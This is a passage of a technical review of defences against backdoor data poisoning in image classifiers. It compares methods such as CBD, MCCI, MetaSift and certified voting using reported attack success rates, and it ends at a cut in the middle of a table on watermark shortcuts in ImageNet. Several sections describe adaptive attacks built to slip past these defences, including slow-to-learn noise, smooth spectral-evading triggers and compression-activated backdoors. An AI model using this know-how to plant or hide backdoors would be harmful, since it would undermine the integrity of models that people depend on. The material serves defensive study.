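Easy clean images also get low weights at first. If the biased network has a loss of 0.05 on a very typical ship and the clean network has a loss of 2.3, the weight is only 0.02. But the clean network can learn about ships from harder pictures, and once its loss on the easy ship has also fallen to 0.05, the weight is 0.5. The clean images don't teach it that a marked horse is a dog, so the marked horse's weight should stay low. But if the clean network does learn the trigger, the weights of the poisoned images also rise to about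 0.5, and training then reinforces the backdoor.

**Nothing about the biased network's representation.** To estimate how strongly $Z$ and $R$ depend on each other, CBD trains a third, very small network called a discriminator. It sees pairs of representations. In a real pair, $z$ and $r$ come from the same image. In a shuffled pair, they come from different images in the same batch. The discriminator learns to give real pairs higher scores, while the clean network changes its representations to make this harder:

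$$\min_{f_C} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[D(z,r)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[D(z,r)]$$

Suppose both representations record whether an image contains a square. They agree in every real pair, but in a shuffled pair $z$ might record a square that $r$ doesn't, because the two come from different images. The discriminator can use this mismatch to tell the pairs apart. When the clean network stops recording the square, this clue disappears. If $Z$ and $R$ were completely independent, real and shuffled pairs would have the same distribution, and no discriminator could do better than chance.

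The gap between the scores follows a method developed for image generators and approximates a distance between the real and shuffled pairs other than mutual information. Both measures are zero only when the representations are independent, so minimizing either one serves the same goal. But a two-layer discriminator could fail to detect a complicated dependence and let the clean network keep a trace of the trigger.

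### CBD's results

Zhang and colleagues tested CBD on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and 12 classes of ImageNet, with 10% of the images poisoned. The table shows the ASRs, in percent, that they measured on CIFAR-10 for CBD, ABL and DBD. The "Trojan" attack uses a patch designed to activate particular neurons, and the "dynamic" attack uses a trigger that varies from image to image.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | CBD |
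|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch | 100.00 | 3.13 | 1.76 | 1.06 |
| Trojan | 100.00 | 3.88 | 3.79 | 1.24 |
| Overlay | 100.00 | 14.60 | 5.12 | 1.96 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 99.32 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Dynamic | 100.00 | 17.26 | 10.21 | 0.86 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 98.55 | 22.24 | 5.86 | 4.24 |
| Average | 99.65 | 10.25 | 4.53 | 1.60 |

With the defense, the average attack success rate was 1.82% on traffic signs and 0.91% on the ImageNet classes, where only four of the attacks were tested. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 87.00%, about two percentage points below a network trained on clean data. The undefended networks averaged 85.14% because poisoning 10% of the images had lowered their accuracy.

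CBD is also cheap. It added between 11% and 17% to the training time, far less than DBD.

A visualisation of the representations fits the explanation. In the biased network, images with a patch formed their own cluster. In the clean network, they lay near other images of the same subject, so horses with a patch were close to horses without one.

The warping attack was the hardest for CBD to defend against on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues think subtle triggers are harder for the biased network to learn in a few epochs, so the clean network has less to avoid. They suggest the same reason for SIG, which had the highest ASR on traffic signs, 5.41%. But SIG had the lowest ASR on CIFAR-10, so subtlety alone can't explain the results.

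They also varied the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% for four of the attacks, all with false labels. At 1%, no attack succeeded more than 1.13% of the time. At 50%, the ASRs ranged from 1.47% for the patch to 8.75% for the warp, and clean accuracy against the warp fell to 70.43%. The results at high rates are impressive, but such rates are not very realistic. The experiments don't cover rates below 1%, which an attacker who wants to avoid notice would use, as in the attacks with 25 or 150 images described earlier. At those rates, the biased network sees far fewer examples of the trigger in its five epochs.

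CBD has two settings, $\beta$ and the number of epochs for the biased network. Zhang and colleagues chose them by training on part of the dataset and measuring accuracy on the rest. This needs no clean data, but the held-out images are poisoned too, so their accuracy measure can favour a backdoored model, as described earlier.

### An attack that tries to be learned slowly

An attacker who knows about CBD would want a trigger that the biased network doesn't learn in time. Zhang and colleagues tried to build one by training a network on the poisoned data and, as it learned, adding noise to each poisoned image to keep the network's loss on that image high. The noise changed no pixel by more than 8 out of 255, which people don't normally notice.

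This worked on the network used to design the noise, where the loss on poisoned images no longer collapsed within a few epochs. The images still planted a backdoor in an undefended network, with an ASR of 99.62% for the patch. Against CBD, the patch's ASR was only 4.31%, and the ASRs for the other three triggers tested were between 2.57% and 5.19%.

Zhang and colleagues think the noise stopped working because the defender's network starts from different random weights. Huang and colleagues gave the same explanation when their adaptive attack on DBD failed. If this is right, the defender's biased network probably still learned the trigger quickly, and the experiment is weak evidence of what would happen with a trigger that really is slow to learn.

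Qi and colleagues' adaptive overlay is a better example of such a trigger, because they designed it to avoid giving the network one overwhelming signal. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) tested CBD against this attack on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned, and measured an average ASR of 60.36% over five runs.

### Is the trigger always what a network learns first?

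CBD depends on the biased network learning the trigger and little else. This can go wrong in both directions.

One risk is that the biased network may not learn the trigger in time. Zhao and Wressnegger note that networks take longer to learn stealthier backdoors. In their five runs against the warp, CBD's ASR averaged 48.19%, with a standard deviation of 42.67 percentage points, so CBD worked well in some runs and failed almost completely in others against the same attack. Small differences in the first few epochs could plausibly cause this, because the biased network's weights are frozen afterwards and later training can't correct them.

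Conversely, the biased network may learn too much about real objects, because some clean images are as easy to learn as poisoned ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, try to fix this with HARVEY, a defence that makes the biased network much more biased. It starts with the half of the dataset that has the lowest loss. Over many rounds, it trains a reference network on the images that look most like poison and makes it unlearn the ones that look clean. It re-sorts the images using the results of each round. After about ten rounds, the network recognises the trigger very well but the objects badly. HARVEY uses this network to sort the dataset, recovers the clean images it rejected by mistake, and trains a new classifier on the clean part.

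In the 2025 tests, HARVEY's ASR was below 2% for all six attacks on each of three combinations of network and dataset. This suggests that learning speed is a good clue for most ordinary attacks and that five epochs of normal training don't make the best use of it. But when Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY against the adaptive overlay a year later, the ASR was 75.42%. If the trigger isn't among the easiest things to learn, a more specialised reference network can't help much, because it specialises in something other than the trigger.

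### What independence costs

The penalty on $I(Z;R)$ pushes the clean network away from everything in the biased network's representation, whether or not the attacker put it there. After five epochs, a network usually recognises quite a few ordinary images, so its representation contains useful features as well as the trigger.

In fact, the clean network can't be both accurate and fully independent. If its representation determines the label, then

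$$I(Z;R) \ge I(Y;R)$$

because $Z$ reveals at least as much about $R$ as the label does. The right-hand side is above zero whenever the biased network's representation helps to predict the label. The term that rewards accuracy and the term that rewards independence therefore conflict, and the outcome is a compromise between them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both parts of the problem. The biased network may learn some real features, and the clean network may lose useful information as a result.

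The simplest way to measure how much CBD lowers clean accuracy is to run it on an unpoisoned dataset. Such a dataset has no trigger to remove, so anything the biased network learns is either a real feature or a natural shortcut. Two groups did this and got quite different results. The table gives clean accuracy in percent. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, the two groups used different networks, so the drops in accuracy are more comparable than the levels.

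| Dataset, no poison | Tested by | Ordinary training | CBD |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | Zhang and colleagues | 89.14 | 88.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) | 94.64 | 92.90 |
| German traffic signs | Zhang and colleagues | 97.74 | 96.54 |
| German traffic signs | Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) | 98.36 | 80.54 |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | Zhang and colleagues | 88.95 | 88.57 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) | 62.22 | 51.00 |

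CBD barely reduced accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but in Zhao and Wressnegger's it reduced accuracy by almost 18 points on traffic signs and 11 on Tiny-ImageNet. The traffic-sign result also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

Traffic signs are easy to learn, so the biased network probably picks up many real features in its few epochs, and the clean network then has to avoid them. The drop on Tiny-ImageNet needs another explanation, since 200 classes are hard to learn in five epochs. It might come from the weights, which make training concentrate on difficult images. Zhang and colleagues didn't test CBD with one part removed at a time, so it's hard to say how much each part lowers accuracy or contributes to the defence.

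Calling CBD "causal" overstates what it does here. Its graph shows why a trigger correlates with a label, but not which features of an image are triggers. CBD infers those from learning speed, as ABL does, and has much the same weakness when learning speed is misleading.

### Telling the classifier about the attack

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Control Through Causal Inference*, stay closer to the adjustment formula, which uses $P(Y \mid X, B)$, the probability of the label given both the image and the attack. An ordinary classifier takes only the image as input. Their method, MCCI, adds a second input that indicates whether someone has tampered with the image, and at test time they set it to "clean" for every image.

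The defender doesn't have a list of poisoned images, so MCCI substitutes the image's frequency spectrum for $B$. The spectrum describes the image as a sum of waves. Slow waves correspond to gradual changes in brightness, as across a clear sky, and fast waves to abrupt ones, as at a sharp edge. Slow waves dominate ordinary photographs. Many triggers add fast waves, because a pasted square has hard edges and an overlay breaks up smooth areas.

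The classifier has two parts:

- A large network takes the image and produces a representation $z$. It can be any standard image classifier without its last layer.
- A small network with six convolutional layers takes the image's spectrum and produces another representation, $z_f$.

A final layer combines the two. The defender trains everything together on all the data, with the given labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, and does not use sorting, unlearning or early stopping.

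If the final layer is a plain weighted sum, the score for "dog" is

$$s_{\text{dog}} = w \cdot z + v \cdot z_f + b$$

For a marked horse image, the small network can detect the odd spectrum and make $v \cdot z_f$ very large. The loss on that image is then nearly zero, so training barely pushes the large network to learn the trigger, and it can still treat the image as a horse. The small network acts much like the tiny branch in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which responded to the trigger before the main network did.

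When the classifier is in use, MCCI gives the small network a clean spectrum instead of the picture's own. This is either the average spectrum of 100 clean images or the spectrum of a single clean image. The term $v \cdot z_f$ is then the same for every picture, so the answer varies only with the large network's output.

This amounts to estimating $P(Y \mid X, B=0)$, the term for which the dataset has no data, because a marked horse with a clean spectrum never occurs in training. Hu and colleagues' theorem assumes positivity, which triggered images violate, so it can't guarantee the answer. The method works if the large network has not used the trigger, and experiments are needed to check whether it has.

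A low ASR only means that the model doesn't classify the triggered horse as a dog. It could still classify it as a truck. Hu and colleagues therefore also report a recovery rate, the share of triggered images that get their original, correct label. The next table shows averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10, in percent. ASD is the defence described earlier that uses a few trusted images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR | Recovery rate |
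|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.3 | 92.5 | – |
| ABL | 80.6 | 7.0 | 78.9 |
| CBD | 76.7 | 30.5 | 48.0 |
| DBD | 84.2 | 4.7 | 78.7 |
| ASD | 83.9 | 2.1 | 63.1 |
| MCCI, average spectrum | 84.0 | 3.4 | 81.2 |
| MCCI, single spectrum | 84.7 | 3.1 | 81.4 |

ASD had the lowest ASR, but MCCI classified the most triggered images correctly. The difference matters most for the attack with sample-specific triggers. ASD's ASR on that attack was only 4.2%, but it classified just 12.6% of the triggered images correctly, compared with 78.9% for MCCI with the average spectrum.

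The results were weaker elsewhere. Against the warp on CIFAR-10, MCCI's attack success rate was 15.5% with the average spectrum and 7.8% with the single spectrum. On ten ImageNet classes, its average recovery rate was about 65% to 67%, but against the sample-specific triggers it was 28% with the average spectrum, compared with a clean accuracy of 71%. Hu and colleagues say that MCCI recovers nearly every triggered image whose clean version it would classify correctly, but the 28% result contradicts this.

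To check that the second input acts as a switch, they did the reverse and gave clean images the average spectrum of poisoned ones. Accuracy fell to 10.27% for the patch attack, about what a model would get by always predicting the target class. For an attack that adds the same adversarial noise to every image, accuracy was still 61.84%, so the switch controlled the model only partly.

MCCI can also protect an existing large network, since the defender only has to attach the small one before fine-tuning. With a patch trigger, it cut the ASR from 97% to zero for a vision transformer, a common type of large image model, and from 99.7% to about 3% for CLIP. The transformer's clean accuracy was 97.3% with a single clean spectrum but 84.2% with the average.

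### Triggers that don't show in the spectrum

How well the substitute for $B$ works depends on how strongly triggers are linked to high-frequency components. Hu and colleagues first tried to hide the patch by blurring the poisoned images in three ways. MCCI kept the ASR at or below 5.12%, though the recovery rate fell to between 63% and 76%.

Then they used optimisation to design a trigger that is smooth from the start and still plants a backdoor. With this trigger, the ASR was 99.34% and the recovery rate was 10.00%, so the defence had essentially no effect. Presumably the small network couldn't detect the trigger in the spectrum, so the large network learned it from the image, and setting the spectrum to "clean" left the backdoor in place.

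Fine-tuning the model on 25 clean images for 10 epochs reduced the ASR to 6–9%. But the defender has to be sure those images are clean. If 10% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 25 images would contain at least one poisoned image about 93% of the time.

Hu and colleagues describe the spectrum as a proof of concept and suggest that a better detector could replace it. They also say they have no proof that the spectrum network will learn the trigger and the large network will learn the objects. They encourage this split by making the spectrum network small and giving it an input that makes objects harder to recognise, but nothing in the loss prevents the large network from learning the trigger.

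In a variant, each network makes its own prediction. The defender trains a weighted sum of the two predictions, then discards the small network. The ASR was at most 3% against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with recovery rates between 76% and 85%. This version needs no clean images. It also doesn't need the causal formula, because no one tells the model that a picture is clean. All the protection comes from having the small network learn the trigger during training instead of the network that is kept.

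## How the defences fare in independent tests

Most of the results so far come from the people who invented the defences. They chose the datasets, the attacks and usually the settings. When other groups repeated the tests, they sometimes got very different numbers, as with CBD's accuracy on clean traffic signs.

To show that a defence works, researchers should show that it lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to roughly the rate at which a clean network would make the same mistake, preserves clean accuracy (CA), and does little harm when applied to an unpoisoned dataset. These results should also hold against an adaptive attack. A low ASR alone proves little, since a network that answers "ship" for every picture would have one. Researchers also have to run the attack without the defence, or they may credit the defence with stopping an attack that never worked.

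### What defence papers usually test

Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers almost entirely from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. (In the review's conclusion, they write "only" on those two datasets, a stronger claim than in the introduction.) About 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images.

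About 58% of the defence papers considered an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a clean model, and only about 5% reported how long it takes to run. The papers most often tested against the patch and overlay attacks, both from 2017, and rarely against clean-label attacks.

### The same defences on larger datasets

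Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments of their own, with 16 defences. They trained three convolutional networks and a vision transformer on MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class. The attacks were the patch, the overlay, the warp, Narcissus and AdvDoor, which adds the same adversarial noise to every image. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also did a run with no poison. The experiments that finished took more than 170 days of computing time.

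Several defences did well on MNIST. PDB and NAD, for example, kept clean accuracy above 90% and reduced the attack success rate to between about 10% and 18%. PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor during training, and NAD repairs a network after training.

The larger datasets were much harder to defend. The table shows results for five of the defences, in percent, averaged over the attacks and networks. I-BAU is another method for repairing a finished network. With no poison and no defence, the four networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K.

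| Defence | CIFAR-100, no poison: CA | CIFAR-100, 1% poison: CA | CIFAR-100, 1% poison: ASR | ImageNet-1K, no poison: CA | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison: CA | ImageNet-1K, 1% poison: ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 | 57.9 | 63.5 | 0.1 | 16.0 | 84.6 |
| NAD | 68.3 | 64.5 | 33.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| I-BAU | 39.6 | 40.2 | 24.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| CBD | 44.1 | 59.9 | 46.0 | 31.2 | 32.7 | 27.8 |
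| MetaSift | 12.6 | 12.3 | 22.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 0.2 |

I-BAU had an ASR of only 0.9% on ImageNet-1K, but the network's accuracy was about 2%. NAD's accuracy of 0.1% is what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 classes. Its ASR of exactly 50% probably means that half of the networks gave the target class for every picture and the other half always gave some other class. PDB didn't finish on ImageNet-1K within the ten-hour limit.

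MetaSift was the only defence that stayed effective on ImageNet-1K, where it kept the attack success rate between 0.1% and 1.4% at all four poisoning rates. But this result covers only three attacks, all of which use false labels. AdvDoor and Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time on ImageNet-1K even without a defence, so they couldn't show whether a defence worked. One class makes up about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K, which limits how many images a clean-label attack can poison.

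Two defences are called CBD. The one in the table is Zhang and colleagues' deconfounding method, which Abad and colleagues cite in their list of tested defences. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes the other, a certified detector that inspects trained networks.

Zhang and colleagues reported an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.60% for CBD on CIFAR-10. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, Abad and colleagues measured ASRs of 30.4%, 46.0%, 13.2% and 37.8% on CIFAR-100, and 20.2%, 27.8%, 58.9% and 1.3% on ImageNet-1K. CBD did much better on MNIST at the lower poisoning rates. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, it reduced accuracy by more than 35 percentage points even when the training data was not poisoned.

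The attack success rates (ASRs) vary too much for the poisoning rate to explain them. They look more like the variation between runs that Zhao and Wressnegger found with CBD. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the ASR also fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

### How MetaSift finds clean images

MetaSift is designed to find a small set of images that are almost certainly clean, for use in the many defences that need trusted images (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022, *META-SIFT*). It isn't meant to remove all the poison.

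Those defences need a trusted set with almost no poisoned images in it. In tests, with one poisoned image among 100 trusted ones, a frequency-based detector caught 3.11% of the poison instead of 99.95%. With 8 poisoned images among 1,000, I-BAU left an attack success rate of 81.82% instead of 12.58%.

People can't reliably pick out clean images by eye. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 workers from three data-labelling companies to check sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, of which 10% were poisoned. The workers missed about 11% of the poisoned images that had false labels. They missed more than 86% of those with correct labels, which is barely better than guessing. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so people might do better on larger ones.

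MetaSift looks for a way to split the dataset in two so that a network trained on one part has a high loss on the other. Each image $i$ gets a weight $v_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means that it belongs to the training part. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on that image of a network with weights $\theta$, the aim is

$$\max_{v} \sum_i (1 - v_i)\,\ell_i(\theta_v), \qquad \theta_v = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i v_i\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

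If the held-out images are horses with a red square and the label "dog", a network trained on the clean images classifies them as horses, so its loss on them is high. If they are ordinary horses, its loss is low because it was trained on many similar images. The best split therefore holds out the poisoned images.

Because trying every split would be impossible, MetaSift trains a second, very small network that sets each image's weight from its loss, and updates the two networks in turn. This takes only two passes through the data. Each pair of networks is called a "sifter". Several sifters, trained with different random seeds, score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of the images. MetaSift averages the scores and keeps the best-scoring images in each class.

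Zeng and colleagues used MetaSift to select 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under 12 different attacks, and none of the selected images was poisoned. They got the same result on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, which they used because they thought the full dataset would take too much computation. They also tried two adaptive attacks, which added noise to the poisoned images to give them a low loss on a clean network or a high score from the sifters. Neither attack got a poisoned image into the selection. But MetaSift can reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, which they say is too little to train a good network on directly.

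That limit probably explains the accuracy of about 12% on CIFAR-100, but it makes the ImageNet-1K result harder to understand. The 71% accuracy on ImageNet-1K matches that of the undefended networks and would be very hard to reach by training from scratch on a small share of the images, so the networks probably started from pretrained weights. If those weights were clean, the low ASR may be due more to them than to the sifting.

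MetaSift assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. In a dirty-label attack with one target class, a poisoning rate of 0.5% on CIFAR-100 adds 250 poisoned images to about 500 real ones, so a third of the class is poisoned. The share is half at a rate of 1%, about 83% at 5% and about 95% at 20%, so three of the four rates break the assumption. MetaSift's ASR rose with the share of poisoned images, from 8.3% at the lowest rate to 22.7%, 47.5% and 68.3%. On ImageNet-1K, even a 0.5% rate adds about 6,400 poisoned images to 1,280 real ones. MetaSift should have failed there too, but the ASR was 0.1%.

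### Several triggers at once

Nearly all tests use one attack at a time, but several people could poison the same web dataset without knowing about each other. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* describes tests with seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on German traffic signs, each with its own target class. Together, the attacks poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and about 10% of the traffic sign images. The networks learned all the triggers and lost little clean accuracy. One trigger, a single altered pixel, didn't work at all on traffic signs by itself but had an ASR above 90% when the other attacks were present.

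Six existing defences, including ABL, activation clustering and spectral signatures, left an average attack success rate of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on traffic signs. Spectral signatures did best on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded against it nearly every time. A frequency-based filter stopped the attacks on CIFAR-10, but it discarded so much data that accuracy fell to chance.

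Neural Cleanse fails when most classes have a backdoor, because it needs the attacked class to stand out from the others. ABL can miss poison that the network learns slowly. In these experiments, the network learned some kinds of poison more slowly than clean images, contrary to what Li and colleagues had found.

The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, looks for images that the network learns unusually fast or slowly. The defender mixes 250 images known to be clean into the training data and records the loss on every image over 30 epochs. BaDLoss compares each image's loss curve with the 50 most similar clean ones, deletes the 40% of images that differ most, and trains a new network on the rest. The average ASR was 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on traffic signs. This is a big improvement, but BaDLoss needs trusted images, and its inventors ran the test in which it did best.

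The same caution applies to *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They used 100 clean images to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with their own method and six older ones. Against a plain patch, all six older methods reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Against DFST, an attack that works on the network's internal features, four of them left it above 90%, while the new method reduced it to 0.70%.

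Independent tests also covered backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the network. Developers often round a network's weights to fewer digits or delete some of them so that it runs on a phone. An attacker who controls the training can make the trigger do nothing in the full network but work in the compressed one, so testing the full network won't reveal the backdoor. Two defences designed for the rounding version did little against an ordinary patch, leaving attack success rates of 96.14% and 83.38%. Someone who only poisons a dataset lacks this control over training, so these attacks matter mostly to people who download finished networks.

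### Are the re-tests fair?

A defence may do badly in a test because the testers used the wrong settings. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they concede that this "may (and probably did)" make several defences look worse than they are. The tests with simultaneous triggers also used default settings.

It's a reasonable complaint. For example, random guessing gives a loss of 2.3 with ten classes but 6.9 with 1,000, so there's no particular reason to expect ABL's loss threshold of 0.5 and 20-epoch first stage to suit both.

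However, the defender can only tune what they can measure. If a defence reduces accuracy to 0.1%, the defender would notice and change the settings or give up on it, so such results probably reflect the defaults more than the idea behind the defence. But the defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't measure ASR or see that the backdoor is still there. When a defence leaves ASR high, default settings therefore seem the fairer test.

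### Guarantees by voting

A mathematical guarantee would avoid much of this argument, because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides one by splitting the training data into $k$ separate parts, training one network on each, and taking a vote among the networks. An image's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding an image changes only one part.

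Suppose 250 networks look at a picture of a horse with a red square. "Horse" gets 160 votes, "dog" gets 60, and the other 30 are scattered. An image that the attacker inserts can affect only one network. At worst, it moves one vote from "horse" to "dog", which narrows the gap of 100 by two. After 50 such images, the vote is tied at 110 each. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the result withstands

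$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

inserted images, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. That gives 50 images if "horse" wins ties and 49 if "dog" does. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number, and in CIFAR-10 that is "dog", so the answer here is 49.

Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the attacker removes one image and inserts another, possibly in a different part. The same vote therefore withstands only 24 altered images. The attack with 500 red squares described at the start would exceed that limit about twentyfold.

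The guarantee also means only that the vote would have come out the same without the attacker's images, not that the answer is correct. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that this helps against a backdoor only if networks trained on clean data would recognise a horse with a square on it. This is plausible for a small square but less so for a trigger like that of Narcissus, which already looks like the target class to a network.

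The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network is trained on so little data. With 250 networks, each one is trained on about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The last column of the table shows how many inserted or deleted images the method can withstand while still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy (%) | Images withstood |
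|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85 | 448 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52 | – |

The vote of 160 to 60 was therefore a generous example. Using more networks allows a bigger gap in votes, but on CIFAR-10 it also makes each network so inaccurate that the guarantee shrinks. With 1,000 networks, fewer than half of the answers are right even without an attack.

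The results are far better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the networks can then learn their representations from the full set of images, without labels. With 1,000 networks, the defence had an accuracy of 89.02% on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 false labels. A backdoor attack also changes the images, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

Training several networks to vote can take less time than training one large network. Wang and Feizi tried voting on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. They made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, because a network with less data can be smaller. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one, but classifying the test images took about six to eight times as long.

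But 16 networks can withstand at most eight inserted images, even if they all agree. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of ImageNet would control 128 images. To withstand that many, the defence would need at least 256 networks, each trained on about 5,000 images, or five per class.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets somewhat stronger guarantees by using each image to train several networks, chosen by a fixed plan. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible, and better guarantees would have to come mainly from networks that need less data. For now, *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) seems right that such methods tolerate only a tiny fraction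 of poisoned images and often reduce accuracy.

The certified detector of Xiang and colleagues offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how many images the attacker poisoned. It takes one picture from each class, adds random noise many times, and records how the network classifies the noisy copies. A small trigger changes a picture only slightly, so if it also works under noise, the network assigns unusually many of the noisy copies to the attacker's target class. The detector compares the results with those from a few networks trained on a small set of clean images. In tests with faint random triggers, it could guarantee detection of 98% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, with false alarms for 6% of the clean ones, and 40% on Tiny-ImageNet, with false alarms for 10%.

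This guarantee protects mainly against faint triggers. The triggers in those tests had a size of at most 0.75, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. By comparison, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on a mid-grey background has a size of about 2.6 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

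## The watermark shortcut in ImageNet and web-scale data

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) described an early example of an accidental watermark shortcut, in which a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's copyright tag.

One classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. It was trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of Flickr photos, and horse pictures on Flickr very often had a watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It also recognised boats by the water around them and trains by the rails. Researchers call this reliance on incidental features the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was watching its owner for cues.

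*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports the tag in roughly 20% of images, presumably of horses, which seems to be what "very often" means. The classifier therefore needed other cues as well. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which measures how certain an explanation is, confirmed with high certainty that the watermark mattered in one horse picture and the rider in another.

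The 2025 experiments also show that a network can rely on a watermark well before this is apparent from its accuracy. The researchers trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and varied how many of the training pictures had a watermark associated with the "zebra" label. At 25%, the watermark already ranked about second in importance among the parts of the picture, but it changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At the highest percentage, it changed accuracy by 50 points. By then the classifier had learned nothing else and labeled every picture without a watermark a horse.

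### Cartons with a factory's name on them

ImageNet-1K has a class called "carton", for cardboard boxes. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many training images in this class have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or of someone to contact there. The text is overlaid on the photo, like a copyright tag, rather than printed on the box. Li and colleagues suspect that such photos are common on the web.

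None of the carton images in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has this watermark. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, recognises only 48% of them (24 out of 50), although its accuracy over all classes is 76%. So the ordinary test contains a small clue to the shortcut, unlike the test with cows on grass. But hardly anyone would notice it, because even perfect accuracy on cartons would raise the overall figure by only 0.05 percentage points, and low accuracy on one class could just mean that the class is hard.

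The missing watermarks are a bit odd, because if 10% of carton photos had one, a random sample of 50 would contain none only about 0.5% of the time. Either fewer training images have watermarks than "many" suggests, or ImageNet's creators collected the two sets slightly differently.

Li and colleagues first looked at saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a prediction. The maps for "carton" highlighted the watermark, but the watermark lies on top of the box, so a map that highlights one also highlights the other. They think this is one reason earlier researchers overlooked the shortcut, though Anders and colleagues had already connected Chinese watermarks with cartons. A better test is to put the watermark on pictures of other things.

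### How ImageNet-W works

Li and colleagues' test set, ImageNet-W, is the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a watermark added to each. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times (捷径捷径捷径) in half-transparent white. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the six characters are 36 pixels high and span almost the full width. A person can still easily see what is in the picture.

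The test produces two main numbers. The first is the change in accuracy over all 1,000 classes, and the second is the change on carton images alone:

$$\text{IN-W Gap} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{marked}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{Carton Gap} = \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{carton}}_{\text{marked}} - \mathrm{Acc}^{\text{carton}}_{\text{clean}}$$

If a network associates the watermark with cartons, the first number should be negative and the second positive. A positive second number is the stronger evidence, because text across a picture normally makes an object harder to recognise.

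With the watermark added, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, so it classified over 13,000 fewer images correctly. Its accuracy on carton images rose from 48% to 88%. Some cartons that it had mistaken for a cradle, a printer or a modem were classified correctly once they had the watermark. The network also labeled watermarked images of a hen, an ostrich and a tiger shark as cartons.

The table shows some of the other models. The last column is the rise in the average probability of "carton" over all 50,000 images. This probability starts at around 0.1% for every model, as expected for one class in a thousand. MAE is a method of training without labels, followed here by ordinary training on ImageNet. SWAG models start from 3.6 billion Instagram images. The CLIP models are "zero-shot", meaning they were not trained on ImageNet's labels.

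| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | IN-W Gap (points) | Carton Gap (points) | Rise in carton probability (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
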